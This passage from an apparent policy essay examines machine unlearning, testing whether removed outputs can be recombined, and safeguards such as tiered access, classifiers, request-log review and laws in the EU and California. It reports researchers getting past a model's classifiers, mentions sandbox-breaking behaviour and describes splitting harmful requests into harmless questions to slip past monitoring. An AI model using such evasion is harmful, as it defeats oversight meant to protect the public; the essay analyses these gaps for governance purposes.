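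The trials may not be independent either. COGFD's 495 test images per theme, for example, came from only 99 combinations. If the five images for a combination always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 99 trials, and a clean result gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of request in the sample. For example, a thousand clean trials with short English questions are no evidence about requests in Portuguese or long conversations. Creţu and colleagues point out that nobody can try every possible input, and that current theory is too immature to prove a generator safe without doing so. Barez and colleagues note a resulting mismatch with privacy law, which treats deletion as either done or not done, while verification can give only probabilities.

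### Testing the result, not the name

A test that searches a model's answers for a forbidden name can miss the removed output, since the model may produce it under another name or none. Drug producers get round a list of named ingredients in a similar way, by switching to unlisted ones. It is better to test what the output does. If a developer has removed a shortest-route algorithm, the tester can run the model's program on a map and see whether it finds the shortest routes, whatever the model calls the method.

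Judging results is harder when no computer can check them. Creţu and colleagues' human raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, and themes such as humiliation are much less clear. An automatic judge is cheaper but may recognise only examples similar to those it was trained on. The tester should therefore compare its ratings with people's ratings on new material before trusting a low failure rate.

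Test results also go out of date. Newer image generators combine concepts more reliably, so a removal method that passed on an older generator needs retesting on a newer one. A developer should repeat the tests after further training, or after giving a language model new tools such as web search, because either can supply what the model was missing.

Barez and colleagues expect the target of removal to need several revisions as people discover new forms an ability can take. Each round of removal further damages a model that earlier rounds have already damaged. If a developer sees the test questions after every round, it may end up removing little more than the answers to them, so an outside tester should withhold some questions and write new ones.

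### Tests that are dangerous themselves

If a test shows that a removed dangerous output can be put together again, the tester has produced that output. Publishing the failures would also show readers which harmless pieces to combine. Researchers therefore often test with harmless stand-ins, such as WMDP's questions or cats in sketch style.

Creţu and colleagues wanted to know whether removing pictures of children from the training data would stop image generators from making sexual images of children. Producing such images would have been unethical and illegal, so they tested whether the generators could make pictures of children wearing glasses. They chose this stand-in because it also combines a child with something that changes the child's appearance. They acknowledge that the real target is more complex, that their test covers only pictures with faces, and that they cannot lawfully check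 whether the results carry over. A more complex stand-in might be closer to the target, but it could require a larger training dataset, since the unfiltered model must be able to draw it before the effect of filtering can be tested.

Stand-ins are best for finding out how a removal method works, such as whether it can separate a pairing from its parts. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. For that, a developer may need to test the real target and restrict what it publishes. It can report the number and type of trials and the failure rate, but show the questions and failed outputs only to a few trusted evaluators. Outsiders then have to take the result largely on trust, as they do when an agency makes a mosaic argument, so at least one evaluator should be independent of the developer.

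The law can prevent even careful testing. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025), a British Home Office minister, explained that companies testing whether a model could produce sexual images of children were breaking the law or taking a serious legal risk, so they couldn't find out when their safeguards failed. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a new defence for technology testing, which lets a minister permit relevant organisations to possess otherwise illegal image generators for purposes such as finding out what they can do. Researchers without permission still have to use stand-ins, so few people will be able to check the most important results.

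## Governing models whose permitted knowledge can be combined

A developer can't rely on removal alone when a model may rebuild the removed output from what it keeps. Developers and governments therefore also control what goes into training, who may use the model and how. Most of these measures resemble a rule in precursor law, but few still work once people can download the model.

| Measure | Closest precursor rule | Does it protect a downloaded model? |
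|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous details out of training | Ban on a substance with almost no lawful use | Yes, though later training can weaken it |
| Keeping two kinds of training material apart | None | Yes, though later training can weaken it |
| Different versions for different users | Weaker products for the public, stronger ones for professionals | No |
| Records and review across requests | Sellers' records and suspicious transaction reports | No |
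| Alerts between companies | Notices between governments about shipments | Only by warning other developers |

### Keeping material apart before training

*Deep Ignorance* gives good evidence that leaving exact scientific facts out of training data can work. AI companies have also promised to keep two kinds of material apart in their training data.

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, organised this commitment with All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology. Their *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content* dates the working group of AI companies behind the commitment to July 2023. Thorn (2024) announced in April 2024 that nine companies had agreed to the resulting principles: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn (2025) later added Amazon and Invoke to the list.

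Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a commitment to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in the datasets for video, image and audio generators. The reason, according to CameraForensics' *How ‘Safety by Design’ principles aim to change the AI industry* (2024), is that a model can combine concepts it learned separately, even if its training data contained no abuse images.

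Precursor law has no close counterpart to a rule that lets a model have either component but not both. The rule is probably a small burden on developers, because most general-purpose image generators don't need adult sexual content.

It is harder to tell how well companies have kept the promise. Meta (2024) committed to applying the principles "as appropriate", which allows sensible exceptions but also excuses. The signers pledged to document their progress publicly, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), the first annual update, reports "real wins". But a company can show what it did to its data much more easily than how much abuse it prevented, and outsiders can't easily check its account of its own datasets. The law also stops most researchers from testing the outcome directly, which is why Creţu and colleagues used a harmless stand-in.

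The main objection to separation is that it suits few other subjects. It works best when each kind of material is easy to recognise and a model can be useful without one of them. Suppose the council wants no cookery model to cover both flour and sugar, or both sugar and eggs. Two models are enough, one for flour and eggs and one for sugar. If flour and eggs must also stay apart, the council needs three. Keeping *n* kinds of material all apart from each other takes *n* models, each nearly useless, and a cook can still consult them all. So separation works well for a few serious pairings, but it isn't a general way to stop recombination.

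### Different versions for different users

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. They block most biology research and tasks such as writing attack code. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This resembles the European concentration limits on precursors, and it works only if the weaker model is good enough for most lawful purposes and much less useful for harmful ones.

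Access can depend on the task as well as the user. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. These customers get the results of one kind of work without free use of the model.

OpenAI announced a comparable programme for cybersecurity work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

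Most evidence that such safeguards work comes from the companies that build them. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it reported that Fable had complied with none of the harmful single requests about cyberattacks sent by an outside partner. Participants in a public contest had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way past the safeguards, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

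Within days, the American government put export controls on both models because researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the controls lasted 19 days. Anthropic then brought Fable back with a new classifier that it says stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The company also said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest models.

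None of these tests measures recombination. A single request that openly seeks harm is the easiest kind to recognise, but requests for the components of a harmful output may each look like homework questions. A classifier must then either block many real homework questions or let the components through.

Anthropic chose to block widely at first, much as a legislator lists a whole family of chemicals. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was that Mythos-class models, using general biological reasoning, did better than specialised protein models at a gene therapy prediction task for which Anthropic had not explicitly trained them. This is fairly direct evidence that a strong model can get further with general knowledge than the small models in the filtering experiments could. At launch,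 Fable therefore passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model.

Broad blocking hinders researchers. Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but a biologist could run into them far more often than a novelist. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent by August, but Fable still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Pogorelec reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version.

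Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocking isn't enough to confirm this, because a classifier blocks less both when it wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests and when it misses more harmful ones. To check, an outside tester would need to send both versions the same mix of harmless and harmful requests, including sets of requests that are harmful only together.

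### Review across many requests

To notice someone assembling a harmful answer from harmless questions asked over several days, a company has to keep records of the questions and read them together.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require 30-day records of everything customers did with its most capable models, even customers for whom it had previously stored nothing. To explain the policy, Anthropic cites espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. By default its staff can't read the stored conversations, and it promised not to train models on them. Thirty days is much shorter than the 18 months for which European sellers keep records of explosives precursors or the eight years in the American DNA policy, but a person's conversations with an AI model usually reveal far more than a record of purchases.

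The privacy objection came mainly from business customers. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't use the models without breaking their duties of confidentiality, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In response, Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an arrangement that leaves the records in storage the customer controls, as its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes. Automated systems still examine the records for misuse. Business customers could use this arrangement by 23 November, according to Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026).

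The Stack notes that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own. OpenAI has also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to find misuse spread over many requests without anyone at OpenAI reading them.

These schemes protect privacy much better, but someone still has to act on a warning. Under Anthropic's scheme, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. That makes sense when a thief has stolen a bank's password, since the bank wants to stop the thief and knows what its staff normally do, but less sense when the customer itself is misusing the model. European precursor law sends suspicious transaction reports to a public authority, not to the buyer.

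One compromise would be to tell the customer first and require a report to an outside body only for the most serious warnings, or when the customer doesn't respond. This would protect most confidential work, although a law firm may reasonably object to any exception.

No public evidence shows how often review across requests catches someone assembling harmless answers into a harmful one. Anthropic's examples are campaigns with many requests and a fairly clear purpose. A person who needs only three ordinary facts leaves much less of a pattern to detect, and a system sensitive enough to find it would also wrongly flag many students.

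### Alerts between companies

When a person divides questions among several companies' models, no one company sees them all, just as no one shop sees every purchase by a person who buys from several. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

Companies can warn each other about a kind of misuse by describing how it works, which lets the others look for it in their own records without learning anybody's name. Sharing the customer's name lets them act faster, but a toxicologist whom one company has wrongly flagged might lose access to every good model at once. Companies that agree on whom to refuse may also face problems under competition law. Under a sensible scheme, companies would probably share descriptions of misuse freely and names rarely, and people would have a way to get mistakes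 corrected.

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The call recognises the value of sharing timely information, between companies and with governments, about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and other "precursor signals of serious harm" (full text in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

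The wording on alerts is weak because the signers recognise the value of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but haven't agreed to create one. A customer who collects harmless answers has caused no incident, although "precursor signals" could be read broadly to include a suspicious pattern. Developers also commit to supporting outside evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

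Accounts of who signed the declaration differ. The Dutch government's version lists nine governments and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. Both include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Stanciuc points out that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. A warning system that leaves out Google and Meta would miss much of the activity of someone who carefully splits a harmful request into benign questions.

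Still, the declaration could make alerts more useful if it leads companies to classify incidents the same way. The drug-control treaties rely on shared definitions, since a notice helps an importing country only if both governments mean the same substance.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that figure. Developers must test these models, including adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

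The computing threshold works like the 30-tonne threshold in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is easy to measure and directs attention to the largest operations, but it is a weak indicator of what a particular model can do. A smaller model trained later may be just as capable without crossing the threshold, which is presumably why the Commission can add models itself.

The duties on these models cover combinations of harmless knowledge, although they mention neither such combinations nor unlearning. A recital that Bogen and colleagues quote refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways a model might lower barriers to entry. A model that assembles dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces lowers those barriers as much as one that has memorised a complete text. In this respect the act resembles the general purpose criterion, which covers a weapon whatever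 its ingredients. It also has the same weakness, because a duty to reduce risk doesn't show a developer where to look for it.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives examples of safety measures, including filtering training data, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. Unlearning isn't among the examples. Under the code, safety measures should also withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning, which many published unlearning methods would fail to do.

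American rules rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

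The California law comes closest to addressing recombination, though mostly by accident. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from another source. A plan that joins twelve harmless components may not be public, even though the components usually are. Whether the exclusion applies could therefore depend on whether a court considers the components separately or the plan as a whole, the same question that divided Quist from the supporters of classification by compilation. The law also uses the word "combination", but to describe harm from a model together with other software, which it excludes if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

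A 2023 federal executive order expressed concern about models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Bogen and colleagues note that the order has since been rescinded. The June 2026 export controls show that the federal government can still act quickly against a particular model without a general rule about dangerous abilities.

### Models that anyone can download

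A downloaded model runs on somebody else's computer, so its developer can't rely on checking or monitoring users. The developer's main opportunities to prevent misuse come before release, when it chooses the training material, tests what the model can put together and decides whether to publish it.

The Paris Call's commitments on this problem are cautious. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's machines. They also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, and say it is important to address this without losing the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, signed the declaration. Its downloadable FLUX.1 model had one of the lowest rates of resisting harmful combinations in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, but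 the declaration doesn't commit the company to any particular improvement.

Those benefits are the main argument against restricting downloads. Nearly all the unlearning experiments described so far required access to a model's parameters, which researchers don't have when they can only query a model over the internet. A hospital or a small company may also need a model it can run without sending private data to anyone.

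Developers can keep many of these benefits by releasing models in stages. They can first host a model on their own computers, where they can monitor its use and change the safeguards, and publish the parameters later if they find nothing alarming. This lets them learn from mistakes while they can still reverse them, though finding little misuse on a monitored service is weak evidence of what people who avoid monitoring would do with the published model.

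The AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some documentation requirements, unless the model carries systemic risk. This limit is reasonable because an unsafe model is harder to correct once it is openly released. However, the duty to report incidents works poorly for these open models, since developers can report only the incidents they learn about and cannot monitor use on private machines.

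### Who decides who may use a model

Under verification programmes, a company decides who counts as a serious researcher. In Europe, a public authority issues licences for explosives precursors, applying criteria set by law, and it sells nothing to the applicant. An AI company writes its own criteria and can change them when it likes, and some of its applicants may be its competitors.

Safety and business interests can be hard to separate even when a company acts in good faith. Fable 5's classifiers also screened for distillation, the practice of training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic reasonably worries that models trained this way could lack safeguards, but the screening also protects the company from cheaper rivals.

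Companies largely control outside scrutiny too. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly gave Britain's AI Security Institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the public can't rely on independent testing if a company can decide each time whether to allow it.

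Giving the decision to governments creates other problems. The American controls in June blocked foreign nationals from the models, and Macron discussed with other leaders how to get access through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported. A French hospital that hackers are attacking has as good a reason to want the best defensive tools as an American one, and its nationality is very weak evidence of its purpose. At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI safety should not be left to technology companies and called for an international forum, according to Newsday (2026).

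A company could voluntarily give up some of this power by publishing its criteria, giving reasons when it refuses an applicant and letting an independent person review the refusal. Detailed reasons may reveal what the safeguards detect, but the company could avoid this by giving those details to the reviewer in confidence, much as a judge can examine a secret document privately instead of accepting an agency's mosaic argument.

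### When a developer offers unlearning as compliance

Unlearning appeals to regulators because it seems to make a model harmless while leaving it otherwise unchanged. A 2024 international report on AI safety, which Bogen and colleagues quote, said that unlearning can help to remove "certain undesirable capabilities", including ones that could assist with weapons and cyberattacks. A company could easily turn this modest claim into the stronger one that a model is safe after unlearning.

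Bogen and colleagues warn policymakers not to accept unlearning by itself as proof of compliance. They want researchers to test each method against the specific law it is meant to satisfy, because laws have different requirements. In a 2019 case about the right to be forgotten, for example, the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in Europe, but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying information. Suppression was enough there because Google runs its own search engine, but it would work poorly for a model that anybody can download and train further.

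Some researchers expect removal and suppression to remain imperfect, so they suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer has made reasonable best efforts. Under this standard, a company that removed specific training data and suppressed related answers might avoid a large fine even if the model still produced something similar. This is fair to careful developers, who should not be punished because a user combined three facts from a school textbook.

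The risk is that reasonable effort becomes a routine in which the developer runs a standard unlearning method, shows that the model no longer repeats the forget set, and files the result. California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that sincerely relied on a weak test might therefore break no rule, even if the model could still reassemble the removed output.

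Regulators can make this less likely by asking for evidence that measures the specific danger they are concerned about. In the invented scorecard on family facts, the model has a low rate of revealing the facts when asked directly, but a much higher rate when users ask through related facts. If a regulator asked only whether the model still recites the facts, a developer could truthfully report the low rate. A regulator who cares whether users can obtain the facts should ask for the higher rate, and should treat a reconstruction test as part of reasonable effort whenever one is feasible.

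Precursor law also suggests what developers should have to do after removing a harmful output. A European shop must report a suspicious buyer even when the product is weak enough for anyone to buy. Similarly, a law on AI could count unlearning as one precaution and still require a developer that runs its own model to watch for misuse and respond when someone shows that the model can produce the removed output again.
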